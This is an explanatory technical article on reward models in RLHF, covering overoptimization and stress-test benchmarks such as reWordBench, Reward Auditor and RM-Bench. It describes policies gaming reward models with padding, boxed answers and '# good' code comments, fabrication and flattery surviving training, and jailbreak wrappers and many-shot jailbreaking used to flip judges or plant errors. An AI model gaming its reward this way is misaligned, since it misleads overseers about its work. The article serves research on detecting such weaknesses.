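# Perturbation and bias stress tests for reward model robustness

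## Reward models, their exploitation in training, and what a stress test checks

A reward model takes a prompt and a response to it and returns a number, higher for a better response. Developers use it in place of human judgement when they train language models, because a single training run can produce hundreds of thousands of responses, far more than people could grade. Training shifts the language model, known as the policy, towards responses that earn higher scores. The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

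Because the reward model only approximates what people want, a policy can raise its score in ways nobody wanted, such as writing longer answers that are no better. Testers use stress tests to look for such weaknesses before training. They start with a fixed collection of prompts and responses, called the audit set, and change the responses in controlled ways, such as paraphrasing them, padding them or planting an error. They then check whether the scores change as they should. These tests take little compute compared with a training run, but it is less clear how much testers can learn from them about that run.

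### Learning a score from preferences

A reward model is usually a language model with one small layer added on top. The layer maps the model's internal state at the last token of the response to a single number, r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the response (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

The training data are pairs. For each prompt someone has compared two responses and marked one as chosen (y_c) and the other as rejected (y_r). The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, links scores to choices:

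P(y_c beats y_r) = σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Equal scores give a predicted probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two. It depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training aims at. A score of 4.48 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores can only be compared between responses to the same prompt. The loss also doesn't depend on why a response was preferred.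 If the better answers in the data also happen to be longer, the reward model can lower the loss by giving longer answers higher scores.

Preference accuracy is the standard check on the result. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, write it as the share of labelled pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score:

accuracy = (number of pairs with r(x, y_c) > r(x, y_r)) / (number of pairs)

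Random guessing gives 50%. The measure uses only the sign of each difference in reward, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5. It also weights every pair equally, regardless of how often the policy would write similar responses.

Critique-based reward models write a judgement in words, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classifies them as generative reward models. Process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning. Rubric-based models check a response against a list of criteria, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives their reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), policies can still exploit an incomplete rubric, in which case a higher rubric score need not mean a better response.

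### What optimization does to a scoring error

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which samples N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged, and a larger N makes the selection stronger. Researchers quantify the strength of selection with KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. For best-of-N they use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 4.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when N = 256.

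Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Most RLHF implementations, Lambert reports as of 2026, subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, so that training maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ the policy at the start, and β the price of drift. This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues restate from earlier work:

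π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The left side is the probability that the fully optimized policy gives response y to prompt x. It equals the probability under the starting policy, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to 1. The smaller β is, the faster the exponential grows with the score and the further the policy moves from the starting policy.

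Dividing the formula for a response *a* by the formula for a response *b* removes Z:

π*(a | x) / π*(b | x) = [ π₀(a | x) / π₀(b | x) ] · exp( (r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β )

If a bad response *a* gets too high a score, its probability after training depends on its lead in score, on β, and on its starting probability. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. Two reasonable ones start at 49% each, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third starts at 2% and is the least acceptable, but gets the highest score. Two different responses drawn from this starting policy will be the two reasonable ones about 92% of the time, so preference accuracy on such pairs is about 92%. Yet the bad response becomes more probable than a reasonable one once its lead over that response exceeds β × ln(24.5), or about 3.2β, and it gets nearly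 all the probability as β shrinks.

A response that starts at one in a trillion would need a lead of about 27β. This is surprisingly small because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of rarity, and if training always reached the optimum, it could exploit almost any error. In practice, training stops short of the optimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, start from the formula's implication that when someone edits a reward model, a feature of the responses, such as the number of headings, should grow in proportion to its covariance with the change in score, measured among the policy's own responses to each prompt. The constant of proportionality at the optimum is 1/β, which was 200 in their main runs, but after 200 training steps they measured 41 to 49.

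Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, address the same point by analyzing the training process. In a simplified setting (one prompt, a linear model, exact gradients), they prove that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable responses barely change the policy over a given stretch of training. Responses scored below the starting policy's average generally gain no probability either, so most errors in that range do no harm. Some errors help, because a mistakenly low score on a mediocre response that the policy writes often can keep training from stalling on it. The proof does not conflict with the formula, because the formula describes an endpoint and the proof covers only a limited stretch of the training that leads there. An error does damage when two conditions hold, neither of which preference accuracy measures: the error lifts a bad response above its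 rivals, and the policy writes that response, or something near it, often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of the damage in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward, as the ground truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning.

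The score from the small reward model kept rising. The gold reward rose with it at first, reached a peak, and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward, counted from zero at the start, followed

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-N curve is a parabola. It peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at d = a/b, twice as far out, where all the selection has bought nothing. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it at N = 60,000, where it held.

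Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more training data also made the fall milder. A larger policy gained less from the optimization but peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty did little more in their runs than early stopping would have, though they warn that this may depend on training settings. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable effect, so distance is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

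Gao and colleagues think the gold reward falls, rather than just leveling off, mainly because optimization produces responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep adding points for length long after length stops helping. They did not test this explanation directly, but they do show that random noise alone would not cause the fall. If the score were the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting on it would be less efficient, but the gold reward would still rise. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) makes the general point that good predictions on the original responses do not guarantee good predictions on the responses that optimization produces. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorizes its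 training examples. An overoptimized policy gets better at earning a flawed score, even on new prompts.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using a model as the gold reward leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. Within that limit, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with openly available models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, including when they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

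More recent runs show less dramatic results. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a KL penalty and found that the gold reward plateaued while the reward model's score kept rising. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in score was not matched by a gain in gold reward. They used two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, matched at a preference accuracy of 0.798, and trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy against each. The unmatched share was 41% under one reward model and 43% under the other for the Qwen policy, and 61% and 66% for the Llama policy. On this measure, reward models of equal accuracy were about equally exploitable, and the choice of policy mattered more. But the two reward models changed the policies' behavior in opposite directions. Before training, the policies made up details 83% and 95% of the time when asked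 about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. After training against the Qwen reward model, both did so at least 97% of the time. After training against the Llama reward model, they did so 17% and 30% of the time, but also left most ordinary factual questions unanswered. Two reward models are too few to support general conclusions about accuracy, but they show that equally accurate reward models can lead to very different failures.

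### What a stress test checks

Liu and colleagues open *RM-Bench* with three answers to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, scored by the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The correct answer explains that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. A second answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it false. A third keeps the error and adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The right-hand columns below show the result of applying the formula for the optimum to the three scores, with β set at 0.1 for illustration and these three answers as the only options. These results are not from the benchmark.

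| Answer | Score | Final share if all three start equal | Final share if they start at 49%, 49% and 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 4.48 | 13% | 46% |
| One-word error | 4.47 | 11% | 42% |
| Same error, longer | 4.66 | 76% | 11% |

Swapping the one word is a sensitivity probe, meaning a change that should alter the score. The swap makes a true statement false, but the score drops by only 0.01. Preference accuracy counts this as a success because the correct answer scores higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.01 corresponds to a 50.25% predicted preference for the correct answer, barely above chance.

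Adding the clause is an invariance probe, a change that should not alter which response the reward model prefers. The clause doesn't correct the false answer, so the true one should still score higher. Instead, the false answer now scores higher by 0.18, so the model gets wrong a pair it had ranked correctly. Over many such pairs, testers report the accuracy drop, which is preference accuracy on the original pairs minus accuracy on the changed ones.

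A reward model needs to be tested both for invariance to irrelevant changes and for sensitivity to planted errors, because either test is easy to pass alone. A model that gave every response the same score would be perfectly invariant. A model whose score changed with any edit, even an added comma, would respond to every planted error.

The table also distinguishes an error that the reward model misses from one that it rewards. Wherever the policy starts, the one-word error keeps nearly the same share relative to the correct answer, while the padded error multiplies its share. In their rent-seeking experiments, Wang and colleagues found that flattery behaved much like the one-word error. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion scored about the same as answers that did not, and the habit persisted through training without growing. A low score on a sensitivity probe may therefore indicate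 a fault that training leaves unchanged, while a preference for the worse response indicates one that training could amplify. The amount of amplification would depend on the starting shares, which cannot be determined from the test pair.

The question is whether a stress test predicts a reward model's exploitability better than its preference accuracy on unchanged pairs does. Exploitability is how far the reward model's score rises during policy training while the gold reward stays flat or falls, though researchers measure it in several ways. Answering the question requires optimizing the same policy against each of several reward models, by the same method and equally hard, then comparing each model's exploitability with its accuracy and stress test result, both measured before training. A narrower question is whether the stress test can still distinguish more exploitable reward models from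 less exploitable ones when their accuracy is equal.

Stress tests could plausibly predict the damage from reward model exploitation better than accuracy does. A policy can vary length, formatting and agreement in almost any response, so if a reward model scores these features too highly, training will reach those errors, whereas accuracy averages over errors of every kind. But the audit set is fixed before training, and the policy may produce responses unlike the edited ones in that set or exploit a weakness that no probe tests. A stress test could also identify the right weakness without predicting the total damage. Distinguishing these possibilities requires many reward models, each with its own optimization run. With only four, a random ordering has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the true one exactly.

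## Rewrites that keep the meaning

The most direct invariance probe rewords a pair of responses without changing their meaning and checks whether the reward model still prefers the same one. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) ran 28 versions of this probe on pairs from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark with about 3,000 prompts covering chat, safety, maths and code, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Some reward models had reached 95% accuracy on RewardBench, and Wu and colleagues suspected that part of this came from quirks of the benchmark.

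### How reWordBench changes a pair

Nine of the rewrites use fixed templates. Five of them put ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the response, add spaces around punctuation, or append a random Twitter handle, a random link or an empty phrase such as "and true is true". Two others paste the chosen response before or after the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it. The last two encode the prompt in a letter-shifting cipher and add a note explaining it.

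Ten rewrites imitate the noise of ordinary use. Some paraphrase the text with a language model, translate it into Spanish and back five times, or convert it to synthetic speech and transcribe the result. Others introduce typos, delete a word, or replace letters with near-identical ones from other alphabets.

The remaining nine rewrites each apply to one subject. For Python code, the rewrites shorten variable names and remove spacing (minification), add comments, or append code that never runs. For maths, one rewrite swaps the way the two responses present their final answers. For safety, four rewrites wrap the prompt in text meant to persuade a model not to refuse.

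Wu and colleagues illustrate the rewrites with a prompt that asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected one names three animals instead of two. The paraphrased prompt asks for two species that inhabit the sea, the chosen response becomes "Shark and dolphin", and the rejected one names the same three animals in a longer sentence. The chosen response should still score higher. The table below uses invented scores to show what might happen instead. Its last column is σ(lead), the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response is preferred.

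| Version of the pair | Chosen | Rejected | Lead | Confidence in the chosen response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Quotation marks around both | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Spaces around punctuation | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 40% |

reWordBench tests whether a reward model still ranks the better response higher after a rewrite. An ideal reward model would give two equivalent texts nearly the same score, but Wu and colleagues don't require this because few rewrites are exactly equivalent. For example, a response inside twenty quotation marks reads worse than one without them, so a reward model may fairly give it a lower score. But if both responses get the quotation marks, both suffer equally and the better one should still rank higher. The benchmark reports the drop in accuracy over all pairs to which a rewrite applies.

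### Results for ten reward models

Wu and colleagues tested ten of the top models from the December 2024 RewardBench leaderboard, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven output a score directly, and the other three are generative models that read both responses and pick one.

| Rewrite | Accuracy drop across the ten models, in points | Models below 50% afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation marks | −4 to 2 | 0 |
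| Spaces around punctuation | 1 to 2 | 0 |
| Typing errors (neighbouring key) | −6 to 17 | 0 |
| Minified code | −3 to 18 | 0 |
| Swapped answer format in maths | −1 to 23 | 0 |
| Chosen response pasted before the prompt | 3 to 43 | 1 |
| Other response's code appended | 17 to 78 | 7 |
| "# bad" on correct code, "# good" on wrong code | 35 to 86 | 8 |

Two rewrites of Python code pushed most of the models below 50% accuracy, the level of random guessing. The first adds the comment "# bad" to the end of every line of the correct code and "# good" to the end of every line of the wrong code. The second copies each response's code into the other response, after the final return statement, where it never runs. The effect of the safety rewrites varied by model. One of them cut the accuracy of a generative model with 70 billion parameters from 91% to 8%, so it nearly always preferred the harmful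 response, while several other models barely changed.

The maths result exposes a flaw in RewardBench. In its maths pairs, the correct response always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one always puts it under an "# Answer" heading. A reward model can therefore get these pairs right by recognizing the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 had the largest loss, falling from just over 95% to 73%. Eight other models lost between 2 and 19 points, and one gained a point.

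Paraphrasing lowered the same Skywork model's score from 91% to 75%, and internlm2-20b-reward's from 88% to 80%. Typing errors usually did less harm. Look-alike letters, which a human reader would hardly notice, did far more, lowering GRM-Llama3-8B's score from 90% to 51%.

QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 70% to 91% when every line of both code responses ended in "# bad". This change should have made no difference, so a rise in accuracy doesn't mean a model is robust. The accuracy drop can also be zero when many pairs flip, because flips from wrong to right cancel flips from right to wrong.

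Among the seven models that output scores, the most accurate one on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 rewrites. This is a reason for caution when picking a reward model from the top of a leaderboard, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because the top four were within about a point of each other on the full set of unchanged pairs, so even small changes could reorder them.

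For *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the benchmark with advice from Wu and colleagues, who had not yet released it. A reward model they trained in the ordinary way scored 80.6% on RewardBench and averaged 60.0% on the rewritten pairs.

In contrast, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect from paraphrasing. Its pairs differ in how well each response suits a particular user. After a language model reworded every response, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, which is within the margin of error. One of the six was internlm2-20b-reward, which lost 8 points to paraphrasing in reWordBench. The results could differ because *Personalized RewardBench* left the prompts unchanged, used a different paraphrasing model, and tested reward models that started at only 60% to 68%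 and so had less accuracy to lose. The starting accuracy of internlm2-20b-reward was also about 6 points lower than in the paper's main results, so the comparison needs some caution. Still, the size of the drop evidently depends on the pairs and the paraphrasing model, not just on the reward model.

Generative reward models are also sensitive to the wording of the instructions that tell them how to judge. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports low agreement between judge models' verdicts when the instructions were reworded, even though people had rated the wordings as equivalent. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar result for models that score a robot's recorded movements against a written goal. Rewording the goal changed the scores, and restructuring the sentence usually did more harm than swapping words. Models trained specifically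 to give rewards were much steadier than general-purpose ones.

### Measuring lost confidence

A reward model can lose most of its lead on every pair without a single flip. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, test for such losses. For each pair they compute the confidence in the chosen response before and after a rewrite, and subtract:

loss = σ(lead before) − σ(lead after)

effect size = average loss / standard deviation of the losses

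Zang and colleagues then use a paired permutation test to check whether chance could explain the average loss. If the rewrite had no systematic effect, each pair's loss would be as likely to be negative as positive. So they flip the signs of the losses at random many times and count how often the average is at least as extreme as the real one. That share is essentially the p-value. They use this test because the losses often don't follow the bell curve that a standard t-test assumes. A reward model fails if the p-value is below a chosen threshold and the effect size exceeds a tolerated margin. A correction limits the false alarms that come from testing ten rewrites at once.

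Suppose the reward model's confidence in the chosen response falls from about 95% to about 60% on every pair. No ranking flips, so accuracy doesn't change, but the odds in favour of the better response fall from about 19:1 to 1.5:1. By the formula for the fully optimized policy with β = 1, training would multiply the probability of the better response relative to the worse one by these same factors.

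Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on pairs from RM-Bench. They applied five rewrites to the prompts and five to the responses. They added typing errors only to the prompts because well-trained language models rarely make them. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant loss of confidence in their results.

| Rewrite | Chat | Maths | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
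| *Prompt:* quotation marks | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Random username | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Random link | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Typing errors | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| *Response:* synonyms | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| Longer version | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Markdown structure | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Translation | 22 | 5 | 4 |
| Translation with added structure | 11 | 1 | 2 |

On the chat pairs, 22 of the 26 models lost confidence under at least one rewrite. (Zang and colleagues give the share as 80.7%, which would be 21.) Newer models were also affected. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had significant losses under two of the ten chat rewrites, synonyms and translation, with effect sizes of 0.35 and 0.44. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from the same series, had significant losses under six, with effect sizes up to 0.55. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model that Zang and colleagues prompted to act as a judge,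 had significant losses under five, but with effect sizes of at most 0.21.

These effect sizes are easy to misread because the formula divides the average loss by the standard deviation of the losses, so a small, consistent loss can have a larger effect size than a large, variable one. For example, an average loss of one percentage point with a standard deviation of half a point gives an effect size of 2, while an average loss of ten points with a standard deviation of thirty gives only 0.33. Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would leave accuracy unchanged but push most confidences towards 0% or 100%, which makes reward models harder to compare.

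The test is also one-sided, since Zang and colleagues count only drops in confidence as failures. When they lengthened the chat responses or added Markdown, the Llama-based Skywork model's confidence rose, with effect sizes of −0.38 and −0.49. Those shifts are about as large as the drop caused by synonyms (0.45). For someone who wants to know whether a reward model ignores style, a shift in either direction is a failure.

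Zang and colleagues compared their measure with the change in accuracy across 50 combinations of rewrite and subject. The correlation ranged from −0.50 to 0.67 and was often near zero. They conclude that the two measures capture different things. Noise could also explain part of the mismatch, because many of the changes were small.

### Checking that the meaning survived

All these results assume that the better response is still better after the rewrite. For paraphrases, Wu and colleagues told the language model to keep the meaning completely the same, and checked a small number by hand. For some other rewrites, they required a minimum similarity between the old and new text, as measured by a language-encoding model. These checks don't guarantee equivalence. In their ocean example, transcription turns "sharks" into "sharps". The paraphrase keeps the meaning but lengthens the rejected response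 from 8 words to 14, while the chosen one stays at 3. If the reward model then preferred the rejected response, the cause might be its length rather than its wording.

Two of Zang and colleagues' example rewrites change the content. In the first, the original text calls a Danish dish "roast beef" and then says that cooks make it from pork belly. The synonym version calls it roasted pork belly throughout, which removes the contradiction. In the second, the original short solution correctly works out that a date falls on a Tuesday, but the longer version arrives at Wednesday.

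The first example is especially worrying for RM-Bench's chat pairs, where the rejected response can differ from the chosen one by a single planted error, as in the pair about Schrödinger's cat. If a rewrite repairs the error, the two responses become equally good, and a reward model should lose confidence. This could account for some of the 20 models with losses under synonyms in chat, and it fits the much lower counts in maths and code, where correctness rarely depends on a word that has synonyms. Reward models may also simply be less steady in chat. The Wednesday error was probably not typical, because no model lost significant confidence when Zang and colleagues lengthened the maths responses.

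*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) has the most relevant check of how often rewrites go wrong, because it covers paraphrased responses and not just questions. A manual check found 39 of 40 paraphrases valid, and a second language model flagged 9 of the full set of 400. The one invalid paraphrase was for a prompt with a single correct answer, such as the name of a country, which leaves nothing to reword. At a rate of one in 40, about 5% of response pairs would contain an invalid paraphrase. That is too few to explain the 16-point accuracy drop Wu and colleagues found, though their error rate may differ because they used a different language model and paraphrased the prompts as well.

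Changes to single words are riskier. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewriting questions, reports that a judge model found the same meaning in all of the formatting changes it checked but in only 74% of the word-level ones. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), people judged that 319 of 328 paraphrased instructions still described the same task, and the remaining risk lay in the choice of words. Even a small slip can change the meaning, as when "standard deviation" became "variance measure" in an example from *AgentRobustBench* (2026). One safeguard is to keep only the rewrites that several judge models all accept. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) did this for paraphrased questions and still found inconsistent answers.

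Some rewrites keep the meaning and still deserve a lower score. Most people who ask a question in English would mark down an answer in Chinese, the target language in Zang and colleagues' examples. Translation makes both responses harder to read, so their ranking should hold, but it is less clear that the reward model's confidence should, because a user who can read neither answer has little reason to prefer one. Translation produced more significant losses than any other rewrite in the chat audit, but those losses are among the hardest to call faults. The cipher rewrites raise a similar doubt. The steepest drop there, from 92% to 19%, came from shifting each letter of the prompt by two places, but the explanatory note in Wu and colleagues' printed example describes a shift of 13. A reward model that used the note to decode the prompt would get the wrong text.

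A real failure may also not matter for training. A policy does not write its own prompts, so it cannot exploit a reward model's sensitivity to a username or a typing error in them. It is also unlikely to produce look-alike letters from other alphabets. Srivastava and colleagues similarly argue that paraphrases do not reflect the more complex variation that a reward model encounters in use. A policy can easily exploit other weaknesses. It can put any final answer in a LaTeX box, whether or not the answer is correct, and a policy that writes code could learn to end its lines with "# good".

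When a rewrite keeps the meaning, a shift in raw scores matters even if every ranking holds. Wu and colleagues found that some rewrites with little effect on accuracy still changed the scores a great deal, and they suspect that this could destabilize reinforcement learning. An equal shift for all responses to a prompt is harmless, but a policy can choose the form of its responses. In the invented example, a response without quotation marks earns 1.5 points more than the same response with them, so training would discourage the marks. A ranking test that adds the marks to both responses cannot detect this preference, so a tester has to change only one response to measure it.

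## Length, formatting and subtle factual errors

RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger's cat example, pairs responses in different styles to test whether a reward model favours one style over another. Liu and colleagues designed it to fix a weakness of earlier benchmarks such as RewardBench, where the better response often comes from a stronger language model than the worse one. A reward model can do well on such a benchmark by recognizing the stronger model's style, without distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones. In RM-Bench, the same model writes both responses wherever possible, and length and formatting vary independently of correctness. Developers now often report RM-Bench scores alongside scores on RewardBench, which *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes as close to saturation.

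### How the errors get in

For chat, Liu and colleagues took prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests for comparing chatbots. They removed 286 that don't depend on facts, such as "How are you feeling today?", and kept 519. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the correct answers. It would not normally falsify them, so they used many-shot jailbreaking to make it insert factual errors. This technique fills the prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour until the model continues the pattern. Human annotators then checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained a factual error, and dropped any prompt that failed either check. The number of surviving prompts is 183 in the paper's text, but 129 in its statistics and in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a later reward model.

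For maths and code, Liu and colleagues used errors that GPT-4o made unprompted instead of planting them. They had GPT-4o answer each problem several times, with enough randomness that the answers varied, and kept one correct answer and one incorrect one. They compared maths answers with the known solution and ran unit tests on the code. They dropped problems that GPT-4o always solved or always failed, which left 529 maths pairs and 228 code pairs. These errors should be closer than planted ones to what a policy writes in training. However, the maths check covers only the final answer, so a solution with faulty working can still count as correct.

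In 157 of the safety pairs, the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The correct response answers it, and the wrong one, which GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be over-cautious, refuses. In the other 284 pairs, the prompt is harmful. GPT-4o wrote the correct response, a refusal, and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful one, so the difference between the two is not subtle.

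Each response then appears in three styles. GPT-4o's default answers are long and use Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the Markdown to produce a detailed plain-text version, then summarize that version to produce a concise one. A correct chat answer averages 40 tokens when concise, 351 when detailed and 423 with Markdown. For code, the averages are 503, 628 and 664. The concise version is therefore about a ninth as long as the detailed one in chat, but four-fifths as long in code.

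The right and wrong answers are also imperfectly matched. In chat, the wrong detailed answers are about 16% longer than the correct ones, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher will slightly favour the wrong answer even when both are in the same style. A summary that keeps a ninth of the text could also leave out the planted error, and the checks that Liu and colleagues describe would miss this because they come before the restyling. Both concise answers would then be correct, and neither would deserve a higher score.

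### The matrix of nine comparisons

Writing the correct answer and the wrong answer in three styles each gives nine comparisons per prompt. The accuracies below are invented, but their pattern is typical.

| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Detailed | 88% | 72% | 56% |
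| Detailed with Markdown | 92% | 80% | 74% |

Normal accuracy averages the three diagonal cells, where both answers have the same style: (70 + 72 + 74) / 3 = 72%. Easy accuracy averages the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct answer is longer or better formatted: (88 + 92 + 80) / 3 = 86.7%. Hard accuracy averages the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has that advantage: (40 + 30 + 56) / 3 = 42%. The overall score is the average of these three accuracies, 66.9%.

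The separate cells also distinguish the effect of length from that of formatting, which the Easy and Hard averages do not. Accuracy differs by 48 points (88% versus 40%) between the two cells that pair a concise answer with a detailed one, but by only 24 points (80% versus 56%) between the two that pair plain text with Markdown.

A reward model that judged only content would have the same accuracy in every cell. One that judged only style would get 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and about 50% on Normal, for an overall score of 50%. Most reward models lie in between, and it helps to split the correct answer's lead into two parts:

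lead = advantage for being correct + advantage for style

The second part is positive on Easy pairs and negative on Hard ones. Hard accuracy is therefore the share of Hard pairs in which correctness affects the reward more than the wrong answer's better style does. At 50%, the two effects roughly cancel in a typical pair. Below 50%, the reward model does worse than chance, scoring the wrong answer higher in most pairs.

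High Hard accuracy can also come from a bias against length and formatting. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the best Hard accuracy of the 20 leading models in Liu and colleagues' results, 69.4%, but only 57.5% on Easy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an existing length correction was applied to the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. Hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, Easy accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6%, and the overall score stayed at 71.3%. The correction had replaced a preference for longer answers with a preference for shorter ones. Hard accuracy should therefore be read alongside Easy accuracy, and a small gap between them is a better sign than high Hard accuracy alone.

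### Scores in 2024 and since

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest overall, with 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Of the top 20 models, 13 scored below 50% on Hard.

The Skywork model averaged 95.7% in safety, 69.5% in chat, 60.6% in maths and 54.5% in code. Its Hard accuracy was 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, so it scored the wrong answer higher in about seven pairs out of ten. Yet the styles differ least in length in these two domains. A likely explanation is that the errors barely affected the reward model's scores, so even a small advantage in style decided the ranking. Results for Nemotron-340B-Reward, which gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, fit this explanation. Its correctness scores for right and wrong answers were clearly separated in safety but overlapped heavily in maths and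 code.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table includes reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge.

| Reward model | Reasons first? | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | No | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | No | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | No | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
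| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
| Same, 40M version | No | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |
| RLBFF baseline (Bradley–Terry) | No | 89.2 | 82.0 | 64.2 | 25.0 |
| RLBFF, given a principle | No | 85.5 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 5.0 |
| RLBFF, given a principle | Yes | 88.9 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 5.5 |
| RM-R1, 32B, distilled version | Yes | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 12.8 |

The highest scores come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), whose models give a score directly. The developers attribute the gains mostly to data. They used people and language models together to select 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. The 40M version also trained on the discarded pairs, with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. Larger models also had a smaller gap between Easy and Hard. Across the Qwen-based models trained on the same data, it narrowed from 35.5 points at 0.6 billion parameters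 to 21.8 at 8 billion. The starting language model matters as well, since the Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters had a gap less than half as large as the Qwen-based model of the same size.

Reasoning helps most where a reward model can work out the answer, for example by redoing a calculation and comparing results. It cannot supply a fact about the world that the model never learned. *RM-R1* (2025) includes two models with 7 billion parameters. One started from an ordinary instruction-following model and averaged 67.0% in maths and 66.6% in chat. The other started from a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model and scored 83.9% in maths but only 64.0% in chat.

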